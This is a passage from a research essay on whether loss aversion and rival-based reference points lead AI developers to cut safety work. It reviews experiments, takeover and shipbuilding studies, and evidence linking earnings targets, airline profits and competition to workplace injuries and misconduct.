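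To check whether the effect depended on having a peer, Schwerter ran the experiment again with 62 men who had none. A coin toss had given them the lottery task, and they learned that they would otherwise have received €8 or €2. The €8 and €2 groups differed by only 1.8 points, which is not significant. However, the standard errors are so large that the results with and without a peer don't differ significantly either (p is about 0.13). The later, published version of *Social Reference Points and Risk Taking* considers more alternative explanations, including that participants guessed what the experimenter wanted, and concludes that they can't explain the effect. It also reports that diminishing sensitivity seems to play an important role, which is hard to reconcile with Linde and Sonnemans' result.

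The two experiments may disagree partly because a gamble could take Schwerter's participants past their peer but could only bring Linde and Sonnemans' participants level with theirs. If developers behaved the same way, a developer slightly behind its rival might take a risk to overtake it, while one that could at best draw level might not. This is a guess based on two small experiments with different lotteries.

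### Rankings that carry no money

A ranking can also make people care about their position even when it doesn't affect their pay. In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) ran investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Rankings increased risk-taking among professionals who were doing badly, but not among students. Students responded only to tournament incentives, which tied their pay to how they did against others.

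In an earlier draft, based on 204 professionals, Kirchler and colleagues reported that the rankings were anonymous and that adding money to them did not increase risk-taking further. They attributed the effect to professionals' desire for a positive self-image. In *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (2019), Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues then tested public recognition with 330 professionals and 864 students by announcing the winners or the losers. The announcements made little difference to the professionals, because those who were behind were already taking more risk.

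These results may also apply to AI developers. People in a competitive industry responded to rank where students did not, so student experiments could understate the effect of leaderboards on people who build models for a living. Rank also mattered even without a financial reward, which ordinary competition doesn't explain. But wanting to climb a ranking is different from loss aversion, which an experiment could show only by comparing how much people mind losing a place with how much they enjoy gaining one.

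### When a strong rival discourages effort

A rival's success can also make people try less. In Gill and Prowse (2012), in *A Structural Analysis of Disappointment Aversion in a Real Effort Competition*, 120 students competed in pairs by moving sliders on a screen to their midpoints. One student had two minutes to position as many of the 48 sliders as possible. The other saw the result and then took a turn. They competed for a prize of between £0.10 and £3.90, and each player's percentage chance of winning was

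50 + own score − rival's score

Each extra slider therefore added one percentage point to the second player's chance of winning, however well the first had done. Second players worked less after seeing a high score and relatively hard after seeing a low one, although a player who cared only about money and effort would have ignored the first player's score.

Gill and Prowse explain this with a reference point that moves. Suppose a player compares the result with the amount she expected to win, and falling short of it weighs more than exceeding it. If the prize is v and her chance of winning is P, the expected cost of this asymmetry is

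d × v × P(1 − P)

where d is the extra weight on falling short. With a £2 prize and d = 1, the cost is 42p at a 30% chance, 50p at 50% and 42p again at 70%. A player at 30% who tries harder raises her hopes and so her possible disappointment, while a player at 50% who tries harder reduces it. Effort is worth more to the player who is already doing well.

The explanation depends on a reference point that adjusts immediately to both players' efforts. If it were fixed, winning and losing would each have a fixed value, every extra percentage point in the chance of winning would be worth the same, and even a loss-averse player would ignore the rival's score. A company that adjusted its hopes this quickly might give up on a race it was losing instead of cutting safety to catch up.

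A larger experiment did not reproduce the effect. In *Disappointment Aversion and Social Comparisons in a Real-Effort Competition* (2018), Gächter, Huang and Sefton repeated the contest as part of an experiment with 540 participants. Some faced a human rival, and others faced only a "given number", without being told that it came from an earlier rival's score. Behaviour was similar in both versions, although the researchers had expected people to react more strongly to a person than to a number. They found no evidence of disappointment aversion in either version.

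Their participants also responded less to money. An extra £1 in prize money raised the first player's score by between 0.23 and 0.28 sliders, compared with 0.67 in the original data. Average scores were around 20, so even the original effect was small. The slider task may be poorly suited to detecting subtle changes in motivation, since most people seem to work at close to full speed whatever the prize.

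### How large and how general is loss aversion?

Most of the estimates in the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues concern a person's own money or goods, so it doesn't follow that people weigh a shortfall against a peer in the same way. Linde and Sonnemans show how the two are related in a widely used model of fairness by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. A person loses α for each unit by which she trails a peer and β for each unit by which she leads. An extra unit of her own earnings is then worth more when she is behind, by a factor of

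(1 + α) / (1 − β)

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the factor is 2.25, the same as Tversky and Kahneman's λ. But part of it comes from β, the discomfort at being ahead. AI companies seem unlikely to feel much of this, and with β = 0 the factor would be only 1.8. Schwerter looked for such discomfort by having participants share money in a separate game. If those who shared more disliked being far ahead, they should have chosen safer lotteries when their peer had only €2, but they did not.

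Linde and Sonnemans describe an experiment in which Bault and colleagues found that gloating can outweigh envy. Participants became more likely to choose the safe lottery when their opponent tended to choose the risky one, and vice versa. People who most wanted to avoid falling behind would have copied their opponent.

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, put the questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced 94% of the results, although some effects were weaker than in the original. This supports prospect theory as a description of how people treat risk and certainty, but it provides less evidence about λ, because most of the questions compare one gain with another or one loss with another.

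Gal and Rucker (2018), prominent critics of loss aversion, reviewed the evidence in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* and concluded that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains. They argue that some classic findings do not distinguish a dislike of losing from a preference for leaving things as they are. For example, someone who refuses to swap a mug for a pen of equal value may see no reason to bother. Gal and Rucker also point out that loss aversion often disappears when the sums are small.

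Simonson and Kivetz replied that loss aversion depends on the circumstances, and that this is a reason to study when it occurs rather than abandon the idea. Higgins and Liberman argued that the debate had paid too little attention to which reference point people use. Mrkva and colleagues (2020) then tested for loss aversion in more than 17,000 people across five samples. They found it at every level of knowledge and experience, although people who knew more about a subject were less loss averse about it.

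The critics' point about small sums applies to the AI race experiment, whose prize was worth only £2. If loss aversion grows with the stakes, the experiment may understate how strongly people would react when a company's future depended on the result.

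## How company decisions differ from those of individual investors

Most of the people in these experiments made decisions alone and for small sums, and many were students. The people who schedule releases at a frontier developer have done so before. They also answer to boards, investors and staff, who could weaken or strengthen a chief executive's dislike of falling behind. No one has measured these effects inside an AI company, so the evidence comes from traders, Dutch businesses, takeovers and shipyards.

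### Does experience remove the bias?

In a typical exchange experiment, each person randomly receives one of two goods of similar value and can swap it for the other. About half should swap, because about half received the good they like less. Far fewer do, and the usual explanation is that giving something up feels like a loss. In 2003 the economist John List reported that this reluctance disappears among the most experienced traders, who made six or more trades a month and had typically done so for years.

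Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, asked what List's traders had learned. They distinguished uncertainty about which good to choose from uncertainty about trading itself, and conjectured that the second matters more. If they are right, experience may remove people's wariness of trading without reducing their dislike of losses. In any case, major releases are too rare to give a developer's managers as much practice as those traders had.

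Experience did not help professionals in a riskier task. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (a 2002 working paper, published in 2005), Haigh and List compared 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade with 64 students. Myopic loss aversion means that people who dislike losses take less risk when they check results often, because they see more losses. Participants received 100 units in each of nine rounds and chose how much to bet. They had a one-third chance of winning two and a half times their stake, and otherwise lost it. Some saw the result of every round, while others placed the same bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

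A person who judges each round separately should bet only if her λ is below 1.25. If she judges three rounds together, she should bet if it is below 1.56, because one win more than covers two losses. The average bets were:

| | Results after every round | Results after every three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trading-floor professionals | 45 | 75 |
| Students | 51 | 62.5 |

The gap between average bets with infrequent results and with results after every round was more than twice as large for the professionals as for the students, although Haigh and List had expected the professionals to be less affected. Most of the difference arose because the professionals bet more than the students when results were infrequent. With results after every round, the professionals bet slightly less than the students, but that difference was not significant. *Myopic Loss Aversion*, a summary by the researchers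 who ran a later field experiment, reports that professional traders also show the bias in their natural setting.

The result fits the earlier suggestion that a delay looks worse to a team judging one launch than to a board reviewing several years of launches. But Haigh and List's participants had no rivals, so the experiment concerns losing money rather than falling behind a competitor.

### Founders, managers and employees

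Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2016), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship*, tested 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees in the Netherlands. Participants considered ten gambles, each with an even chance of winning €6 or losing a sum that rose from €1 to €10. Entrepreneurs refused 4.77 gambles on average, managers 5.08 and employees 5.29. The average entrepreneur would risk about €5.20 to win €6, and the average manager about €4.90. If value is linear in gains and in losses, the loss-aversion coefficient λ is at most about 1.2 for both groups, far below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25.

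The difference in loss aversion between entrepreneurs and managers is statistically significant but small, at about an eighth of the standard deviation across all participants. Managers didn't differ significantly from employees in the first experiment, and neither did the 66 chief executives among them once the researchers allowed for background. In a second experiment, Koudstaal and colleagues compared the price at which people would sell a bread tray with the price at which others would buy one, and entrepreneurs again showed the least loss aversion.

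A founder might therefore mind a loss slightly less than a hired manager would. Koudstaal and colleagues can't tell whether less loss-averse people start companies or whether running a company changes them. Their entrepreneurs also differ greatly from the founders of AI companies, since 43% had one employee or none. A founder who hardly minds losing €5 may also still hate falling behind a rival.

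### Old share prices in takeovers

Irrelevant reference points can influence even decisions that involve boards, bankers and lawyers, such as takeovers. Baker, Pan and Wurgler (2012), in *The effect of reference point prices on mergers and acquisitions*, studied 7,020 offers for public companies between 1984 and 2007. Offers clustered at exactly the highest price that the target's shares had reached in the past year, and at the highs of the past 13, 26, 39 and 104 weeks, though these past highs should have little bearing on what a buyer pays today. For 52-week highs of a typical size, a high that was 10% higher was associated with an offer premium about 3.3% higher.

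Takeover offers were also 4.4 to 6.4 percentage points more likely to succeed once they rose slightly above the target's 52-week high, after adjusting for the tendency of higher offers to succeed more often. Microsoft's 2008 bid of $31 a share for Yahoo was 62% above the latest closing price, but press reports still compared it with Yahoo's 52-week high of $34.08. One noted that boards typically demand at least the 52-week high.

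Baker and colleagues tested whether an old high affects offers because it reveals what a company could be worth under better management. They used the 52-week high of the whole stock market, which no new manager can restore, and found that it strongly affected offers too. The buyers' shareholders seemed to regard the extra money as a waste. For each 10% of premium that the old high explained, the buyer's share price reacted 2.45% worse to the announcement. Shemesh, in *Behavioral Aspects of Merger Decisions*, examined US offers from 1990 to 2019 and found that the average price the target's shareholders had paid for their shares had a similar effect, in addition to the effect of the 52-week high.

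It is less clear whose reference point this is. The target's shareholders may dislike selling at a loss, but its directors may fear a lawsuit if they recommend a price below a recent peak. Either side may also use the peak as a rough guide to value, which is a mistake in judgement rather than loss aversion. Baker and colleagues say they can't fully separate these explanations.

They focused on peak prices partly because the peak is the same for everyone involved, whereas shareholders bought at different prices. The same reasoning may apply to AI developers. Directors, staff and investors can all see that a rival's model scores higher on a public test, but they may disagree about how much safety work is enough. A group that needs a common yardstick could settle on the rival's score even if few of its members would have chosen it alone.

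### How a company can weaken or strengthen loss aversion

A group's decision rule affects how much one member's loss aversion matters. Suppose five directors vote on the six-week delay from the first section when their company is level with its rival. A director with no loss aversion counts the delay as a loss of 4.8, and one with λ = 2.25 counts it as 10.9. If each thinks the safety work is worth 6 in the same units, those with λ below about 1.24 vote for the delay. Two strongly loss-averse directors can't block the delay by themselves under majority rule, but a single one can if every director has a veto.

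Career risk can make a manager behave as though she were loss averse when she isn't. Koudstaal and colleagues cite earlier work on how unevenly organisations assign blame and credit. If a delay lets a rival take the lead, the manager who ordered it can be blamed, but she can't point to the accident it prevented. After a public failure, the blame may fall on whoever skipped the tests, so career risk can also make managers more careful.

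When a bonus depends on beating a rival, a manager's pay jumps at the point where her company overtakes the rival. If she receives $1 million only when her company's model ranks first, and a delay cuts the chance of that from 60% to 40%, the delay lowers her expected bonus by $200,000. The delay may cost the company's shareholders much less. A bonus for meeting a fixed safety standard would give her a reason to wait.

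Investors' expectations give managers another reference point. In *The Impacts of Performance Relative to Analyst Forecasts and Analyst Coverage on Firm R&D Intensity*, a study of US manufacturers from 1979 to 2005, Gentry (2012) notes that missing analysts' forecasts lowers a company's value and threatens its managers' jobs. Managers may therefore put this quarter's results ahead of longer-term work even if they are not loss averse. Gentry also argues that analysts can limit this problem by monitoring managers.

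A chief executive's own history may matter as well. Baker and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Baker and Xuan, in which the share price on the day a chief executive joined served as a reference point for raising new equity. A founder who controls her company has no such starting date, and fewer people can overrule her, so her reference point, whatever it is, affects the company's decisions more directly.

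### Performance targets and the search for solutions

Organisation researchers have their own theory of how companies respond to a shortfall, which Richard Cyert and James March set out in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, managers compare the company's performance with an aspiration level, the performance they regard as satisfactory. They search for solutions, and consider changes they would otherwise have left alone, mainly when results fall below that level. The aspiration level can come from the company's own past performance or from that of its peers, and only the second involves a comparison with rivals.

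Greve (2003), in *A Behavioral Theory of R&D Expenditures and Innovations*, applied the theory to shipbuilders and separated the decision to spend on research from the decision to launch the resulting innovations. Companies spend more on research when performance is poor, because they are looking for a remedy, and also when they have resources to spare. Whether they launch the innovations depends on managers' tolerance for risk, which in Greve's model rises when performance is low. Gentry reports that Greve and later researchers found that companies tend to raise research spending, relative to their size, when performance is below the aspiration level and to cut it when performance is above.

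An AI developer makes a similar pair of decisions when it funds research and releases a model. If it falls short in capability, the theory predicts more capability research and a greater willingness to launch. The search for solutions would lead to more safety research only if managers saw safety as the problem, for example after a public failure. At other times, safety research would depend on spare resources, so a developer might cut it when money became tight, even if its rivals had changed nothing.

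Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, calculated the aspiration level that a company draws from its own past as a weighted average:

new aspiration = α × old aspiration + (1 − α) × latest performance

Aspirations adjusted quickly at 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995, where the best-fitting value of α was 0.1 for return on equity and 0.3 for return on assets. If a developer's lead over its rivals fell from six months to one and its managers adjusted at the slower of these rates, they would regard a lead of 2.5 months as normal after a year and about 1.5 months after two. Comparing a former leader with a company that never led, as the race models suggest doing, might then reveal loss aversion only in the first year or so after the lead disappeared.

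Audia and Greve also tested a peer benchmark, the average performance of the other shipbuilders in the same year. A company's own past performance affected its investment, but the peer benchmark had no clear effect. They suggest that managers saw their shipyards as too different to compare. In a 1998 study of radio stations, which are much more alike, Greve found strong effects of peer performance.

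### Gambling to recover, or freezing

Prospect theory and Cyert and March's theory both predict that a company below its aspiration level will take more risk. In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the opposite, that organisations under threat become rigid, because stress narrows the information managers take in and they fall back on what they already know. Audia and Greve reviewed the evidence and found only six studies that showed an effect of performance below the aspiration level on companies' risk-taking. As performance fell, companies took more risk in four of the studies and less in the other two.

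James March and Zur Shapira offered a way to reconcile these results. Managers who focus on the aspiration level see a shortfall as a gap they can close, so they take risks. Managers who focus on the point at which the company would fail see the same shortfall as a step towards bankruptcy, so they become cautious. Audia and Greve reasoned that small companies would start to focus on survival sooner because they have fewer resources to absorb losses.

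The shipbuilding study measured risk-taking by factory expansion, since shipyards can't easily get rid of specialised machinery if demand falls. Its estimates imply that with return on equity 10 percentage points below the company's own past level, the smallest company, with 538 employees, would end the year with about 7% less machinery than if it had matched that level. The largest, with 78,104 employees, would have about 31% more. In some of the study's other analyses, the large companies didn't react to the shortfall.

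These results conflict with the idea that a struggling company gambles because it has nothing to lose, which is why the laggard takes risks in Cabral's models. If AI developers behave like shipbuilders, a rich company that has fallen behind is more likely to take a big risk to catch up than a small one that is running out of money.

The effect of caution on safety is harder to predict. A small shipbuilder in trouble stops spending on projects with uncertain returns, and a developer's managers might see a safety team as such a project. They might also keep to their usual release schedule because it is familiar. A company that became rigid under threat could therefore cut safety work even if its managers did not want to take more risk.

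### How good are the measurements?

Researchers choose the aspiration level after the fact, much as economists can choose a reference point to fit a decision. Audia and Greve, for example, tried different values of α and kept those that best fitted the data. However, they tested both an internal and a peer benchmark, and reported that the peer benchmark failed.

The way researchers measure risk-taking can also create a false effect. Many studies use research spending as a share of sales. If a company keeps spending $10 million on research while its sales fall from $100 million to $80 million, that share rises from 10% to 12.5%, even though the company hasn't decided to take more risk. Audia and Greve avoided this problem by looking at investment in machinery and factories.

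The difference between large and small companies remained after Audia and Greve controlled for cash flow. This is evidence against the explanation that small companies cut investment because they had no cash, whatever their managers' attitude to risk. Audia and Greve also found that expansion strained the finances of small companies but not of large ones, which fits their account of why small companies held back. Still, 11 companies in one country's shipbuilding industry are a narrow basis for predictions about AI.

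Pooling more studies has not produced a consistent answer. *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback–Response Relationship* combined 263 effect sizes from 156 studies and found average effects between −0.106 and 0.055, depending on the setting and the outcome. If these are correlations, even the largest explains only about 1% of the variation in what companies do. An earlier review of 113 studies, *Organizational Responses to Performance Feedback* (2021), also tried to explain why the effects vary.

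Part of the variation may come from which peers companies compare themselves with. *Self-Assessment versus Self-Improvement Motives*, a meta-analysis of 99 studies, proposes that a company's reason for comparing itself with others affects how it responds. A developer that wants to know how it is doing might look at its closest competitor, while one that wants to improve might look at the leader. The same developer could be ahead of its closest competitor but behind the leader, so a researcher who picks the wrong rival could misread its behaviour.

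Even a strong effect of aspiration levels would not show that managers are loss-averse. They may search for solutions after a shortfall because it shows that something is wrong, and stop once results are satisfactory because searching takes time.

### Which AI developers are likely to compare themselves with rivals

Frontier developers resemble radio stations more than shipyards in that they sell similar products to the same customers, and outsiders run their models through the same tests. Managers therefore have little reason to think their company is too unusual to compare with its rivals. This makes them more likely to use rivals as a reference point for capability than for safety, where developers' methods and disclosures differ more.

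OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised billions of dollars from investors who could have backed a competitor, so their managers have to explain how they compare with rivals. Falling behind could raise the cost of the next funding round, which gives managers a reason to watch rivals even if they are not loss averse. March and Shapira's account predicts that if funding became scarce, managers would shift their attention from the rival to survival.

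**Units inside large companies.** Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta develops its models alongside its social networks. A failed model is less likely to bankrupt a company with other large businesses, so its managers can focus on the performance target. The shipbuilding results suggest that such companies are the most likely to take a costly risk when they fall behind their target. Whether a rival prompts them to take it depends on the parent company's target, which could equally be growth on last year. The parent also has more customers to lose if a careless release goes wrong.

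A listed company's managers face analysts' forecasts every quarter and see its share price every day. Haigh and List's results suggest that such frequent feedback makes a loss-averse person less willing to accept a temporary setback.

Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together held a majority at Alphabet. Other shareholders can't remove them, so a missed forecast threatens them less. Founder control weakens the pressure from investors' expectations, but it also leaves fewer checks on a founder who is determined to beat a particular competitor.

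Some AI developers have boards with a safety mandate. Anthropic gave the power to choose a majority of its directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept control of the business. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security, and a safety committee can halt a release. These rules favour judging safety against an absolute standard rather than against rivals, but they still allow the comparison, because directors could decide that staying among the leading developers serves the mission.

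A board may also have little real power if employees disagree with it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Employees with other offers have a reason to compare their company with its rivals, and managers have to care how it compares. Employees could compare safety as well as capability, since Amodei says some recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices.

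A change of chief executive could help researchers separate managers' reference points from the company's circumstances. If new leaders treat the position they inherit as normal, as Baker and Xuan's result suggests, someone who takes over after a developer has lost its lead should be less eager to gamble to regain it than their predecessor. The comparison would be imperfect because boards often replace a chief executive to change the strategy.

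## Safety and performance targets in other industries

Few companies publish what they spend on safety, but US employers have to log injuries and airlines have to report accidents. Several large studies use these records to check whether work or travel becomes more dangerous when a company is close to a financial target.

### What executives would give up to meet a target

*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports survey answers from senior executives at 312 public companies. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value.

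The executives also considered a project that would return 16% a year, when the company's cost of capital was 12%. Taking it on would reduce the quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share.

| Earnings without the project | Earnings with the project | Average stated chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | about 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | about 60% |
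| $1.40 | $1.30 | about 50% |

The project costs 10 cents in every row, but executives were less willing to pay for it once earnings were at or below the forecast, as loss aversion around the forecast predicts. If executives had cared only about whether they missed the forecast, they should have become willing again at $1.40, where they would miss it anyway. Graham and his co-authors had expected more executives to be willing at that level.

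However, in interviews executives gave reasons that don't require loss aversion. They feared that missing the forecast would make investors suspect hidden problems and would damage their careers. The survey recorded only what people said they would do, and half the companies were in the top fifth of listed companies by sales. Technology companies were more inclined than others to give up the project to meet the forecast.

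### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) looked for the same behaviour in injury records from 2002 to 2011. They had more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. They compared companies that met analysts' forecasts, or beat them by no more than 2 cents a share, with companies that missed them or beat them by more. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees in the first group and 3.69 in the second. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12% in their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

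Among companies that just met forecasts, injuries were more common where discretionary spending had fallen unusually far and where each employee produced more. Companies don't report safety spending separately, so the spending cuts are only a rough sign that managers saved on training or supervision. Higher output per employee suggests that people worked faster or longer, and they may have skipped precautions to save time.

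The main weakness is that nobody assigned companies to these groups at random. A late rush of orders could push a company just past its forecast and also exhaust its workers, even if no manager was thinking about the forecast. This would explain the difference between the groups only if such rushes were more common among companies that just beat the forecast than among those that beat it comfortably, which is possible but not obvious.

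The result also fits loss aversion poorly. In the worked model of an AI developer, a company that is behind gives the least to safety, because every extra unit of speed still reduces a loss. By the same reasoning, companies well below their forecasts should have at least as many injuries as those that just met them, but Caskey and Ozel found fewer. A jump in value at the point where a company meets its forecast explains this better. A company 20 cents short can't close the gap by skipping a training course, so it has no reason to skip one.

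Investors can create that jump. Caskey and Ozel mention that eBay's share price fell 22% when the company missed a forecast by one cent. Even a manager with no loss aversion would try hard to avoid such a fall.

Later researchers used the same comparison for other kinds of harm. Raghunandan (2021) studied wage theft, such as refusing to pay for overtime, and found it nearly 14% more likely at companies that just met or beat forecasts. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study by Thomas and colleagues, in which releases of toxic substances were 15% higher when companies were close to their forecasts. These results make it less likely that the injury finding is a quirk of the injury data, but they aren't fully independent confirmation because the researchers identified pressured companies in the same way.

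Analysts' attention to safety may also improve it. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found lower injury rates at companies followed by more analysts. These companies also invested more in safety and were more likely to put safety clauses in the chief executive's contract. In the published version (2021), the association is stronger at companies with weak internal governance and in industries with few union members. A company with many analysts may be safer on average and still cut corners on safety in a quarter when its earnings are a cent short of their forecasts.

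### Airlines close to their profit goals

Peter Madsen's 2013 study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 found a similar peak in risk near a target. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profitability was close to its goal, according to BYU News (*BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*). For every 10% that an airline was above or below the goal, an accident was 7% less likely.

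The airlines had 915 accidents in those 18 years, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. Madsen repeated the analysis with 5,829 less serious incidents and got the same pattern. He doubts that managers deliberately cut safety to meet a goal, and thinks people unknowingly take risks to reach goals.

Madsen bases each airline's goal on its own recent past, but its managers may have had a different target in mind. An airline whose profits have moved far from their usual level may also be changing its routes, aircraft or staff, any of which could affect accidents.

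*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) cites two studies in which serious accidents were more likely at airlines with lower operating margins. Madsen argues that findings on profit and safety conflict because earlier researchers looked for a straight-line relationship. If risk peaks when profit is at an airline's goal, safety would improve with profit in a sample of airlines mostly above their goals and worsen with profit in a sample mostly below.

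### Shortage of money without a target

A company may cut safety spending because it is short of money, whatever its target. Cohn and Wardlaw tested this with 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 US workplaces between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt was higher by about 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries were also more common at companies with less cash, but that relationship disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself over time.

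They then used three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. In 2008 companies with debts falling due struggled to refinance them. Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil producers had for their other businesses. In each case injuries fell when companies had more money or rose when they had less. A change in cash flow of one standard deviation changes injuries by an estimated 8% to 12%.

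The individual tests have weaknesses. The oil test relied on 150 affected workplaces belonging to 19 companies, and in the 2008 test the two groups' injury rates were already following different trends before the crisis. Cohn and Wardlaw accept that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that no single alternative easily accounts for all three. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports their view with evidence from a different kind of financial pressure. Workplace safety got worse after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors pushed them to cut costs.

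A boom can make work less safe, even though it brings in money, because it also makes time more valuable. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied US metal mines, whose revenue depends on world prices. When the price of a mine's own metal rose, injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially, because the output lost to each hour of precautions was worth more. When a mine's cash flow rose without its output becoming more valuable, injuries fell. By analogy, new money from investors might help an AI developer's safety work, while a surge in demand for its models might harm that work.

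### When competitors affect compliance

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) directly measured the effect of competitors, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't compete by charging less, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

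Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each additional competitor, about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed passed. Stations that had opened within the past year responded most strongly to competition. They had few regular customers and couldn't attract more with low prices.

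Stations don't choose their locations at random, and drivers with cars that may fail might seek out areas with many stations. Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, but not its condition. Having more stations nearby did not raise the pass rate at the 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and therefore had no customers to lose. Competition also had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch stations.

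Carmakers may respond similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* reports that companies under competitive pressure commit less misconduct, spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Companies did worse in their markets after misconduct, but the effect was significant only when they faced competitive pressure.

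These results may differ because customers want different things. A driver whose car would fail an emissions test wants a lenient station, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which station the driver chooses. When customers themselves object to misconduct, competition lets them switch to another firm.

### Forecasts, past results and rivals

These studies are easy to read as evidence about rivals when most of them concern something else.

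| Study | What the researchers compared companies with | Role of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | Analysts' forecasts, the company's past earnings and zero profit | Indirect, through forecasts |
| Caskey and Ozel | Analysts' forecasts | Indirect, through forecasts |
| Madsen | The airline's own recent past | None |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | No benchmark, only debt and cash flow | None |
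| Bennett and colleagues | No benchmark, only the number of stations nearby | Direct, but as competitors for customers |

The benchmarks also overlap. Suppose a company earned $1.00 a share last year, and analysts raise their forecast to $1.05 because its rival has just had a strong quarter. If the company is heading for $1.03, it will beat last year's earnings but miss the forecast, and it may be behind its rival too. If its managers then cut training, researchers studying forecasts would attribute the cut to the forecast, even if the managers were thinking only of the rival. In the executives' survey, more than four in five respondents said the same quarter of the previous year was an important benchmark, compared with about seven in ten for analysts' forecasts.

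Only Bennett and colleagues isolate the effect of rivals, and they measure the number of rivals rather than how a station compares with them. To test whether stations use rivals as a benchmark, researchers would need to hold the number of stations constant and record how lenient each one is. They could then check whether a station reacts more strongly when its pass rate is below its neighbour's than when it is the same distance above. Even then, a stronger reaction might be a response to losing customers rather than to the comparison itself.

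### Learning from a competitor's accident

A rival's accident can make other companies safer. Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin (2007) studied US freight railroads and the accident rates they aspired to. Railroads whose accident rates were close to that level learned mainly from their own experience. Those further away, in either direction, benefited more from other railroads' operating and accident experience. A company dissatisfied with its safety record may therefore study other companies' accidents more closely, although new rules or equipment introduced after an accident could also produce some of the improvement in safety.

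Financial trouble doesn't necessarily make companies ignore safety warnings. INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones* describes Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve's study of when airlines sell off aircraft models that seem less safe after accidents that destroy planes. Airlines with poor profits responded more strongly to safety concerns. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* attributes this to managers becoming more cautious when profits are below their goal, to protect the company's survival. Safety records still tend to decline when profits are low, according to the same article. An airline might replace a suspect aircraft, a visible decision made by top managers, while saving money on everyday work that few people notice.

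Another study led by Madsen found that US airlines learn well from accidents but overlook too many near misses, Newswise reports. Crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, but very few of those errors lead to an accident.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

Injuries are common enough for a large company to notice when safety gets worse. The average company in part of Cohn and Wardlaw's analysis had 16,739 employees, which at their average injury rate means about 690 injuries a year. A 12% increase would add about 83, roughly three times the variation expected from chance alone. If an AI developer's shortcuts raised the yearly probability of a catastrophe by the same proportion, from 1% to 1.12%, the chance of ten years without one would fall only from 90.4% to 89.3%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore give the developer almost no evidence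 about whether the shortcuts mattered.

Smaller AI failures, such as data leaks and harmful answers, happen much more often than catastrophes, so the workplace studies are a better guide to them. For catastrophic risk, a developer has to learn from near misses and tests, the kind of evidence that even airlines tend to neglect.

Employers also pay for many of the injuries they cause. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that one injury costs a company about $99,000, though they caution against giving the figure much weight. Insurance premiums rise with a workplace's injuries. Among companies that just met forecasts, Caskey and Ozel found injury rates 4.8% lower in states with high premiums than in states with low premiums. Rates were also more than 6% lower where unions were strong, and lower at companies that relied on government contracts, since a poor safety record can disqualify a bidder. An AI developer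 pays no premium that tracks its risk of causing a catastrophe, and its assets limit what victims could recover. With fewer of these restraints, a developer close to a target might cut safety more than an ordinary employer would.

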